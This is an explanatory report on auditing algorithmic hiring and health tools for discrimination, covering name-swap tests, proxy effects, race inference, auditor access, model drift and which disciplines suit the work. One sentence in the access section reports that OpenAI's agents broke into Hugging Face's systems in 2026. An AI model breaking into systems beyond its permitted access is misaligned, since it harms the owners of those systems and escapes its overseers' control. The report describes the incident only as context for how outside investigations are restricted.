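
Even small details of the test can change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two relevant studies. One used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues to the same group identity changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. The other varied only names, in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and asking for a rating rather than a ranking mattered about as much as the applicant's group.

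An auditor therefore needs to know how much the answers change when the applicant's qualifications and apparent race stay the same. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) measures this by swapping one white woman's name for another's and making trivial changes to a résumé's formatting. If those edits move the rankings as much as changing the applicant's apparent race does, the auditor can't attribute the change in rankings to race.

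An auditor who looks only at the average gap between groups might miss instability, which can be a problem in its own right. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million résumé summaries that language models wrote for someone else to assess. Changing the candidate's name left the facts largely the same but sometimes altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less predictable in both directions instead of consistently favouring one group.

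### Why swapping names can miss a disparity

When an auditor changes only a name, the test removes all the other differences between real groups of applicants. Suppose a tool ignores names but marks people down for a career break, passing 60% of applicants without a break and 30% of those with one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a career break | 80 | 40 |
| Of those, how many pass | 48 | 24 |
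| Applicants with a career break | 20 | 60 |
| Of those, how many pass | 6 | 18 |
| Total who pass | 54 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The women's impact ratio is 0.78, which is below four-fifths, but no decision changes if the auditor replaces every "Emily" with "Ryan". Whether the disparity is lawful depends on whether career breaks predict performance, and an auditor who only swaps names won't know to check this.

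Pymetrics's games don't use names, so an auditor can't test them by swapping names, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in the company's records. Removing names from a résumé doesn't rule out discrimination either. Another study, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that language models can infer a person's group from a résumé's prose even without identifying details.

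Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to preserve the links between traits that name-swapping breaks. They used US population surveys to generate 60,800 résumés in five occupations, so that education, experience, names and places of residence vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the total effect of belonging to a group into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

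The qualifications are education and years of experience, which an employer may be able to justify using. The proxies are name and address. Suppose women gain 3 points over men through better qualifications but lose 3 points because of their names and addresses. The two groups then have the same average score and the total effect is zero, but the breakdown shows the 3-point penalty for names and addresses.

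The size of a proxy's effect can depend on the applicant's qualifications. If a woman's name lowers the score of a strong résumé by 4 points and a weak one by 2, there is no single correct figure. Yu and colleagues calculate the effect both ways and take the average, which here is 3 points. They tested eight AI models and found patterns of discrimination that did not show up in overall comparisons.

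This method depends on deciding in advance which traits are legitimate qualifications, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other classifications are possible. Years of experience, for instance, will partly reflect career breaks, and an auditor can't use statistics to settle whether experience should count as a legitimate qualification.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, met the same difficulty in applying a paired test to records of real people. Barach's tool replaces each person's protected traits and their close proxies with those of the advantaged group, then flags any decision that changes. In a test on US census records, with high income standing in for a successful application, a reviewer who checked the top 5% of cases would have found 55% of the people whose outcome the traits had worsened. That could save the reviewer a lot of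 time, but the figure includes only harm through the proxies that the auditor thought to include. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the legal threshold, because the supposedly neutral features also differed between the groups.

### Reviewing the design

An auditor can look for the source of a disparity by reading the system's documentation and code, interviewing the engineers, and checking where the training data came from and which inputs the model uses. The most important question is often what the developer trained the model to predict, known as the target variable. Databases don't record who is a "good employee", for example, so the developer has to choose a substitute. A poor choice can disadvantage a group even if the model predicts the substitute accurately, as happened with a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs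 instead of their needs.

Pymetrics used current employees as its substitute. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database, so the model favors applicants who play the games like current staff. If an employer has mostly hired one group, or picks an unrepresentative set of employees as examples, the model may learn that group's style of play. A reviewer could identify this risk before anyone applied.

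But a design review can't show how the system will treat real applicants. In the audit that Pymetrics funded and advertised, researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact among real applicants in dozens of positions. Both findings can be true, since the real applicants may differ from the people in the data the developer used for its check.

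### Reviewing the organisation's procedures

Two employers can use the same software and treat applicants very differently. An auditor reviewing procedures asks who chose the tool, what instructions recruiters receive, which score leads to a rejection, who can overrule that rejection, and what happens to complaints. The auditor gathers evidence from policies, logs and interviews, and by following a sample of applications through the process.

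Some of Pymetrics's clients saw only "recommend" or "do not recommend", others saw a red, yellow or green label, and others saw applicants divided into fifths. Bommasani and colleagues assumed the first format when they calculated impact ratios, so an auditor would have to ask each employer which cut-off it used. Recruiters also don't always follow the software. Earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that, when there are fewer applicants, recruiters may shortlist 18% to 31% of those ranked in the bottom half.

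Aviation has much more experience with this kind of audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Analyses blamed both flight-control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review and the pilots' lack of training in how to respond to its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the gap in training. Aircraft makers must now undergo independent audits of how a plane's components, software and operators work together.

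AI auditors have little comparable practice. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on auditing an AI system beyond the model itself. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or outlined an approach without applying an existing one, and only 12% concerned hiring. So there is little evidence about how well procedure reviews find discrimination. These reviews also can't measure a disparity, so an auditor would need to combine them with records or tests.

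### When nobody knows the applicants' race or sex

To compare groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations never ask people for this information, and those that do often get incomplete answers. In the Pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and sex for 52%. Missing data is also a problem in New York's mandatory audits.

People's own answers are usually the most accurate source of demographic data, but the people who answer may not be typical. If 100 disabled people apply and 40 pass, but only 20 of the 100 mention their disability and 12 of those 20 passed, the auditor will calculate a selection rate of 60% instead of 40%. Employers can also leave gaps in the data. Pymetrics's clients decided whether it could collect demographic data, so an employer could make its own positions impossible to audit. Bommasani and colleagues required at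 least 30 applicants with a known race, and could calculate Black applicants' results for only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

The alternative is to infer a person's group from other information. First names are a rough guide to sex. For race in the United States, auditors often combine surname and address in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with that surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

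P(race, given surname and address) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(address, given race)

For example, suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.5 × 0.03 to 0.5 × 0.01, or three to one, so the estimated probability is 75%.

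If the auditor then counts this person as Black, the chance of a mistake is one in four. Random mistakes make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a tool actually selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 20% of the people the auditor assigns to each group belong to the other, the measured rates will be 57% and 48%. The measured ratio rises to 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

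Mistakes in inferring applicants' race can exaggerate a gap if they aren't random. An auditor who infers race from addresses will identify Black applicants most reliably in segregated neighbourhoods. If people there are poorer on average, and the tool gives lower scores to applicants who show signs of poverty, the auditor will overestimate the disadvantage Black applicants face in general.

Some groups are much harder to recognise from a résumé than others. Keita and colleagues tested whether four language models could tell which group each résumé was meant to represent when it included names and affiliations. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. A name or address often gives no sign of disability, so Mobley's claim of disability discrimination would be especially hard to test this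 way.

### Access, data and computing power

Auditors and companies often argue about how much of a model an auditor should see. Goyal and colleagues studied how much that access helps compared with more data or computing power. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of each resource. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final decisions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each decision and then the model's internal calculations, one layer at a time.

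For the first task, the researchers built 1,650 small models with different fairness gaps and asked the auditor to estimate each gap. The figures below are the reductions in average error, where the largest possible error is 1.

| Change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| More queries, up to 100 (for all but the smallest auditors) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| More computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |

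Access made little difference because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of outputs. The denominator of the z formula gives the typical error due to chance. With 50 queries per group and a pass rate of 50%, it is √[0.25 × (1/50 + 1/50)], or 0.10. With 5,000 queries per group, it falls to 0.01.

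This assumes that the answers are genuine, but evidence given to an auditor can be falsified. In a second task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the auditor could tell if a reported answer was the model's actual response to the query. With access only to final decisions, the auditor did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised performance to about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More data also helped, but only when the auditor had access to more than the decisions, and mostly up to about 100 queries per model.

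The models in both tasks had only five inputs each and used artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial résumé screener, though the reasons behind them probably will. An auditor who has good grounds to trust the company's answers can manage with many queries, but otherwise needs to see inside the model.

Auditors also need information about real applicants, which extra queries can't provide. In these experiments, the researchers chose the makeup of the population. A real auditor could send a résumé screener a million invented applications and still not know how it treats the people who apply.

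### Why companies refuse access

Companies commonly refuse auditors access because of trade secrets and privacy, and both concerns have some basis. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to work out some of its features, extract some of its training data, or use its answers to train a competing model. Applicant records contain sensitive personal information, and a discrimination audit requires some of the most sensitive, such as race and disability.

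Contracts can deal with part of this. Bommasani and colleagues signed a non-disclosure agreement covering companies' proprietary information, and had access to the data for a limited period. In return, Pymetrics had no power to edit, restrict or veto their research. Other companies have insisted on more control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working in OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

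Terms of service are a barrier for people who have no agreement with the company. Many websites prohibit the false identities and automated queries that a paired test or a fictitious applicant requires. A company that detects a tester can close the tester's account, and researchers in the United States have also worried about prosecution under anti-hacking law. Buying ordinary access to a language model avoids some of these problems, but a rejected applicant or a journalist usually can't buy access to an employer's screening tool.

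European law has only partly changed this. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act, which covers hiring software, created no similar right. Researchers studying such systems had to rely on companies and agencies to give them access voluntarily. Sometimes they received only documents, as in a study of the algorithm Austria's employment service used to assess job seekers.

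### When the audited model changes

Many organisations use language models run by a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The provider can change the model at any time, so an audit can go out of date even if the organisation changes nothing.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly this can happen. Facchini asked language models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

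Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. It had kept its name, but the same test showed that its biases had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is strong (p = 0.005), but no individual change was significant under the strictest test, so Facchini can't say with confidence which biases changed.

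Sex, unlike an elite education, is a protected trait, and every model favoured female founders to some extent in every round. The preference for women in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations in five weeks. Each model had only one such repeat, so it is hard to know how much of this change was lasting.

Replacing a model can also move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the earlier results and checked only the amounts would conclude that the bias had mostly gone.

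Organisations may get little warning when a provider changes or withdraws a model. Facchini read the providers' policies and contracts and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a shutdown, although their policies promised six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one version of its Gemini model to a newer one while keeping the old name, so an employer's software could have kept working with no sign of the switch. In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year, which is longer than any of the promised notice periods.

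Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed date. Facchini also recommends requiring providers to announce changes and label every response with the exact model version that produced it. An employer can also avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where the model stays the same until the employer changes it.

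## Which disciplines are equipped for the work?

Bommasani and colleagues measured racial gaps in Pymetrics's recommendations but did not test whether its games predict job performance. A statistician can measure the gaps, but a psychologist is better equipped to test the games. If the games predict performance poorly, a lawyer would have to judge whether the employer still has a defence, and a computer scientist might be able to build something better.

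An audit raises at least seven questions, and the table lists the disciplines with the most expertise in each. Industrial-organisational psychology is the study of people at work, including how employers select them.

| Question | Disciplines | Characteristic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups could the system harm, and how? | Sociology and anthropology | Interviews and observation |
| What standard applies? | Law | Statutes and past cases |
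| Does the score measure what it is supposed to? | Industrial-organisational psychology; expertise in the field of use | Reliability and validity studies |
| How large is the disparity? | Statistics | Estimates and significance tests |
| What causes it? | Economics; expertise in the field of use | Experiments and causal models |
| Is there a better design? | Computer science | Retraining the model with a different target or inputs |
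| Can the evidence be trusted? | Accounting | Independent checks of records against a written standard |

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

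The hospital they studied automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Unlike most outside auditors, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what its developer had trained it to predict, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

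The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' costs averaged $4,995. The algorithm was close to fair by the calibration standard that some researchers used to defend COMPAS.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

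Sicker patients usually cost more because they need more care. But patients generate costs only when they receive care, and Black patients received less. They cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and bias among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

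To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

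| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have justified any of the three targets, but the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

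The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the developer and the researchers tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

A statistician who tested the algorithm only against its own target would have passed it. Many experts would have passed it too. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar models. The four researchers came from public health, emergency medicine, health policy and a business school. Between them they knew how to measure illness from medical records, and that spending understates the needs of people who struggle to get care. Other researchers had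 known about that gap for at least two decades. Their new step was to check whether the algorithm's target had the same flaw, and they needed machine-learning skills to show that a different target would work.

The audit relied on one assumption from the hospitals, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Testing this would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra help.

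### When a score measures nothing

A psychologist would call the health algorithm's fault a failure of validity, the degree to which a score measures or predicts what it is supposed to. The score was a valid predictor of cost but a much poorer measure of need.

Employers have used psychological tests since the early 1900s, so psychologists have had a long time to work out how to check them. They usually begin with reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, describe the classical theory, which splits each score into two parts:

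observed score = true score + error

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. If measurement errors are random, a score's correlation with job performance can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.25, for example, can't correlate above 0.5 with performance. A reliable test can still be useless. An employer could measure applicants' heights very consistently, but the measurements wouldn't help identify good accountants.

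Psychologists often accept a reliability of 0.80, but Nunnally and Bernstein, whom Rhea and colleagues cite, set a minimum of 0.90 for decisions about individuals and recommend 0.95.

Rhea and colleagues applied these ideas to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. The vendors treat the two sources as interchangeable, but both products gave substantially different personality profiles depending on the source. Crystal also frequently gave different scores to the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. An auditor who compared only the average scores of men and women could easily have missed these inconsistencies.

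The team included data scientists, a psychologist and a journalist, Hilke Schellmann. In a separate test, Schellmann had found that automated phone interview software produced "English competency" scores even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese.

A tool that predicts nothing can pass a disparity test. Suppose an employer's software selects half of the applicants at random. With enough applicants, it will select men and women at nearly the same rate, so the impact ratio will be close to 1. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this kind of result an "illusion of neutrality". Webster tested eight AI résumé-screening platforms, first with matched fictitious résumés and then with résumés that did not suit the job or had manipulated keywords. Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased in the first test could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience in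 the second.

Random errors can also hide real discrimination. Suppose a tool passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.67. A fault then makes half of its decisions random, with a pass rate of 50%. The overall pass rates become 55% and 45%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.82, so the tool now passes the four-fifths rule only because of the random errors.

Webster recommends that every audit test a tool's competence as well as its bias. The Uniform Guidelines give US employers little reason to test competence if the tool shows no adverse impact.

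Psychologists also have a blind spot about the outcomes they use to judge tests. Validity studies in hiring often rely on supervisors' ratings, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that racial and gender biases affect those ratings. A test could then achieve high validity by predicting whom a prejudiced manager will like. Employers also don't always listen to psychologists. A 1965 review found little evidence that personality tests predict job performance, and several later surveys agreed, but employers kept using them.

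### The case for engineers

Engineers, social scientists, lawyers and accountants could each argue that auditing is mainly their kind of work. Engineers would argue that discrimination by software is a software defect, so the people who understand models should find and repair it. The 84% reduction in the health algorithm's bias is good evidence that such repairs can work.

Computer scientists can also detect some kinds of unequal treatment that are not visible in the decisions alone. Ferrara proposes a test for models that approve two groups at the same rate but for different reasons. For each decision, the auditor uses a technique called Shapley values to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the score. The auditor then trains a second model to predict each person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups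 differently.

A positive result still needs interpretation. If a lender's model relies on income and two groups have different incomes, the contributions of income will differ too, and the second model may tell the groups apart. An engineer can report this, but whether income justifies the difference is a legal and ethical question. Results from another of Ferrara's methods, which tests whether an applicant's rank is still related to group membership after accounting for relevant qualifications, also need legal and ethical interpretation.

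Engineers may also be able to ease a conflict that psychologists had treated as fixed. In the "diversity-validity dilemma", selection methods that predict performance better also produce larger gaps between groups. Webster cites Kassir and colleagues' study of 60 models that a hiring platform had built with fairness as a constraint, covering about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. However, the researchers had ties to the platform, and some individual models could have had ratios well below the average.

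The engineers' weakness is that they tend to accept the problem as others define it. A team asked to make the health algorithm more accurate would have made it better at predicting cost. The audit Pymetrics funded had a similar limit, because the computer scientists checked how the company had trained its models, not how the models treated real applicants.

### The case for social scientists

Social scientists can reply that software mostly reproduces existing inequalities, so an auditor needs to understand those inequalities first. The health algorithm supports their argument, because its fault lay in the relationship between race, medical care and spending.

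Economists are particularly well equipped to look for causes. Kline and colleagues, for example, used fictitious job applications to identify individual companies that discriminated, which ordinary hiring statistics could not have done. Data that doesn't come from an experiment is harder to interpret. Kusner and Loftus explain why in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), with the example of records of who gets a work visa. The records might look the same whether officials consider an applicant's religion or only the country of origin, since the two are related. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs an experiment or knowledge of how the officials work.

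Experiments that change only a name can underestimate discrimination, so Kusner and Loftus also recommend drawing on the social sciences, including qualitative research, to identify influences missing from the data.

Sociologists and anthropologists gather this kind of knowledge through interviews, observation and the close reading of documents. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) takes a similar approach, using interviews with nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. They described pressure from their organisations to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. An auditor who tested only a model's outputs would not learn about that pressure. But nine interviews can't show how common such pressure is, or how much it affects anyone's chance of getting a job.

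Qualitative findings can also be hard for a developer to use. The head of internal auditing at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about design workshops that had produced "lots of sticky notes" and perhaps a few product tweaks, but had never affected the model, the code or the data.

### The case for lawyers

A discrimination audit is supposed to hold someone to account, and lawyers know what the law requires and how to prove a breach. They have also noticed problems before engineers did. In 2016, the lawyer Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas described how existing US law failed to deal with biased algorithms. Kusner and Loftus credit Selbst and Barocas's work with helping to start the research field of algorithmic fairness.

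Courts can also catch errors in how people use a system. Forensic laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. Each laboratory must first test the software to establish which kinds of sample it can analyse reliably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes two federal cases in which courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established.

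Lawyers are less well equipped to judge whether the testing was done well. In another federal case, the court treated the software's compliance with published standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A lawyer reviewing the health algorithm would have learned that it excluded race and predicted costs accurately for both groups, and might have seen no reason to look further.

Legal categories can also narrow an audit. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked Pymetrics's chief science officer about transgender and intersex applicants, he replied that the law did not require clients to check for disparate impact on very small groups, and that the samples were a real problem. The company's chief executive worried that correcting a model for combinations of traits, such as race and sex, might count as disparate treatment.

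### The case for accountants

Accountants have experience checking claims that clients want people to believe. *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes that AI auditing follow the model of financial auditing. The government would make audits compulsory, professional auditors would follow established standards, and public officials would oversee the auditors. Each audit would cover the data, the model and how an organisation uses it.

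Their main illustration is an imaginary insurer whose software charges more in certain parts of a town. After customers complain, an auditor submits test applications and traces the problem to old data from when many young drivers lived there. The auditor introduces controls, and later audits check that the company is following them. The example plausibly shows how regular audits could help, but discovering the problem depends on data science skills. There is little evidence so far of accountants finding discrimination that other auditors had missed.

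The genotyping software offers a real test of auditing against a written standard, although the audits concerned accuracy in general and not discrimination. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence, if the suspect did not)

A ratio well above 1 is evidence against the suspect. The leading product, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its creators. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how a laboratory should test such software before using it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compares the standard with five laboratory reports on STRmix. All five could be read as meeting the standard's requirements, but they fell well short of its aims.

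| Aim of the standard | What happened in the audits |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of people in each sample, which an analyst has to estimate in a real case |
| Decide in advance what counts as acceptable | Reports said that the ratio for a true contributor should be "high", without specifying a figure such as 1 or 1,000 |
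| Test enough samples | To check consistency, one laboratory used a single four-person sample and another used eight samples |
| Set limits on the software's use | No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

The analyst's estimate of how many people contributed DNA to a sample strongly affects the software's result. In a 2021 audit by New York City's laboratory, users underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of these the software failed to recognise someone whose DNA was present. Maryland's laboratory found in its own tests that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

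The standard's wording allowed this. The standard required laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, but not to set a pass mark or measure how wrong estimates affected accuracy. An auditor who checked each report against the list of requirements could have approved all five.

The researchers read the standard as generously as they could. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. The study therefore shows what the standard allows, and an official inspector might be stricter. Five reports are also a small sample, since 91 US laboratories use STRmix.

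Two of the researchers are forensic DNA experts who often testify in court, and their experience led the team to focus on practices that put defendants at risk. For example, three of the five audits did not deliberately include samples from relatives, who share more DNA than strangers do and are therefore more likely to be falsely matched. The team found the other gaps largely by reading the reports closely and classifying their contents, a method from the social sciences.

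The laboratories also employed forensic specialists, so knowledge of the field was not enough. People who work in a field can get used to its ordinary errors, as health-care companies did when they accepted cost as a measure of need. Accountants could help because they routinely insist on evidence and independence, but they would still need experts from other disciplines to tell them what to measure and how much error is too much.

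### How auditors work today

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first broad survey of the people doing this work. They identified 438 individuals at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Fifty-six of the respondents had taken part in an audit.

Most of the auditors relied mainly on numbers. Nearly four in five checked a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and as many checked the quality of its training data. Only about half looked at the company's engineering process, or at whether people could report harm or appeal. The four most common methods were all quantitative. The least common included examining the diversity of the development team and the protection of whistleblowers. Only 7% of auditors used a standard set of methods and tools, and most built their own.

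People in the field thought a good audit required a different balance. Close to 80% of all respondents considered qualitative risk assessment necessary, about the same proportion as for technical review. Respondents disagreed more about whether an auditor could focus on unequal outcomes and ignore the code and methodology behind them. Among all respondents, 74% rejected that idea, but only 33% of in-house auditors and 38% of independent ones did. The last two percentages are each based on about a dozen people.

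Age, race and sex were the only protected traits that more than half of the auditors considered. Although 65% said they examined combinations of traits, very few shared an example that would allow anyone to check the claim.

The survey dates from 2022, before New York City's audit requirement took effect, and most respondents were American. It also did not systematically include community-led audits, so it probably understates the amount of qualitative work. Still, the auditors it describes would have been well prepared to measure a gap in selection rates, but less likely to ask whether the software had the right target.

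### What affected people know

Some researchers argue that the people a system judges have knowledge that no discipline can supply. A blind applicant may know, for instance, that an online test did not work with a screen reader. If the applicant gave up, the test produced no score, and an auditor who analysed only the scores would miss the problem.

Auditors rarely put this argument into practice. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 41% of auditors said that involving the people most at risk was critical, but only two respondents provided documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of the difference. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that the work is "messy" and often means taking a train to where people live and sitting with them. She said a public meeting was no substitute.

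A few examples show what such involvement can achieve. Twitter's users noticed bias in how its software cropped photographs, and the company responded in 2021 by publishing the code and offering prizes for demonstrating further harms. The statistician Kristian Lum invited people who had been through the bail system to speak at academic conferences. Kusner and Loftus say this led to closer collaboration with researchers, including a 2018 tutorial on the effects of detention before trial.

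The genotyping study suggests that audit standards can neglect the people affected when those people have no say in writing them. Under ASB 018, audits should give a laboratory's "customers" confidence in the evidence. The researchers take "customers" to mean those who pay for the work, such as prosecutors, but a defendant has much more reason to worry about a false match. They recommend involving defence lawyers in writing such standards, because these lawyers have an incentive to find weaknesses that laboratories and prosecutors might overlook.

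These examples are good evidence that affected people can tell auditors where to look. They are weaker evidence that no expert could have found the same problems, since an engineer could have found the cropping bias by testing a wider range of photographs. Affected people also usually can't detect a disparity on their own. Many of the patients in the health study would not have known that software was scoring them. They could have told an auditor why they had missed appointments, but it took someone with the scores and the medical records to discover that the software treated their lower spending as a sign of better health.

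## Can developers and deployers audit their own systems?

A developer's staff can read a system's code, inspect its training data and rerun earlier versions. An employer's staff can look up who applied, who passed the screening and how the new hires performed. Outside auditors often struggle to get access to these systems and records.

Insiders can also act earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that outside audits tend to happen after a system has begun to affect people, whereas an internal team can delay a release or persuade the company to abandon a project. Developers can easily compare alternative models because they already have the data and the means to train them. The developer of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness helped test a better target, but only after outside researchers had found the problem.

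### A five-stage internal audit

Raji and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for auditing a system before launch. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medicine and finance, and describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A dedicated audit team leads the audit, while engineers and product managers supply documents and explanations. The paper follows two invented clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

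1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's ethical principles apply. They review the intended use and write a social impact assessment, which covers whom the system could harm and how badly. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who built each part of the system and who can act on the findings, and they interview the engineers. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. With the child abuse tool, a false positive could break up a family and a false negative could leave a child in danger.
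3. Artifact collection. The auditors check that the necessary documents exist, including a datasheet on the training data and a "model card" on the model's purpose and its performance for different groups. If something is missing, they can make the engineers write it or write it themselves. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger, which tells the auditors to test older faces.
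4. Testing. The auditors try to produce the failures they have predicted. They might give the child abuse tool a range of family profiles and vary details that correlate with race or poverty. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree a repair plan with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and ask customers to opt in, while the company building the child abuse tool might cancel it. The auditors keep all the documents in a "design history file", modelled on the one US law requires for medical devices, and summarise them in a report.

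The procedure doesn't specify how large a disparity is acceptable. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could develop similar thresholds for ethical problems, but they don't propose any. An auditor who finds an impact ratio of 0.85 could compare it only with the company's general commitment to fairness.

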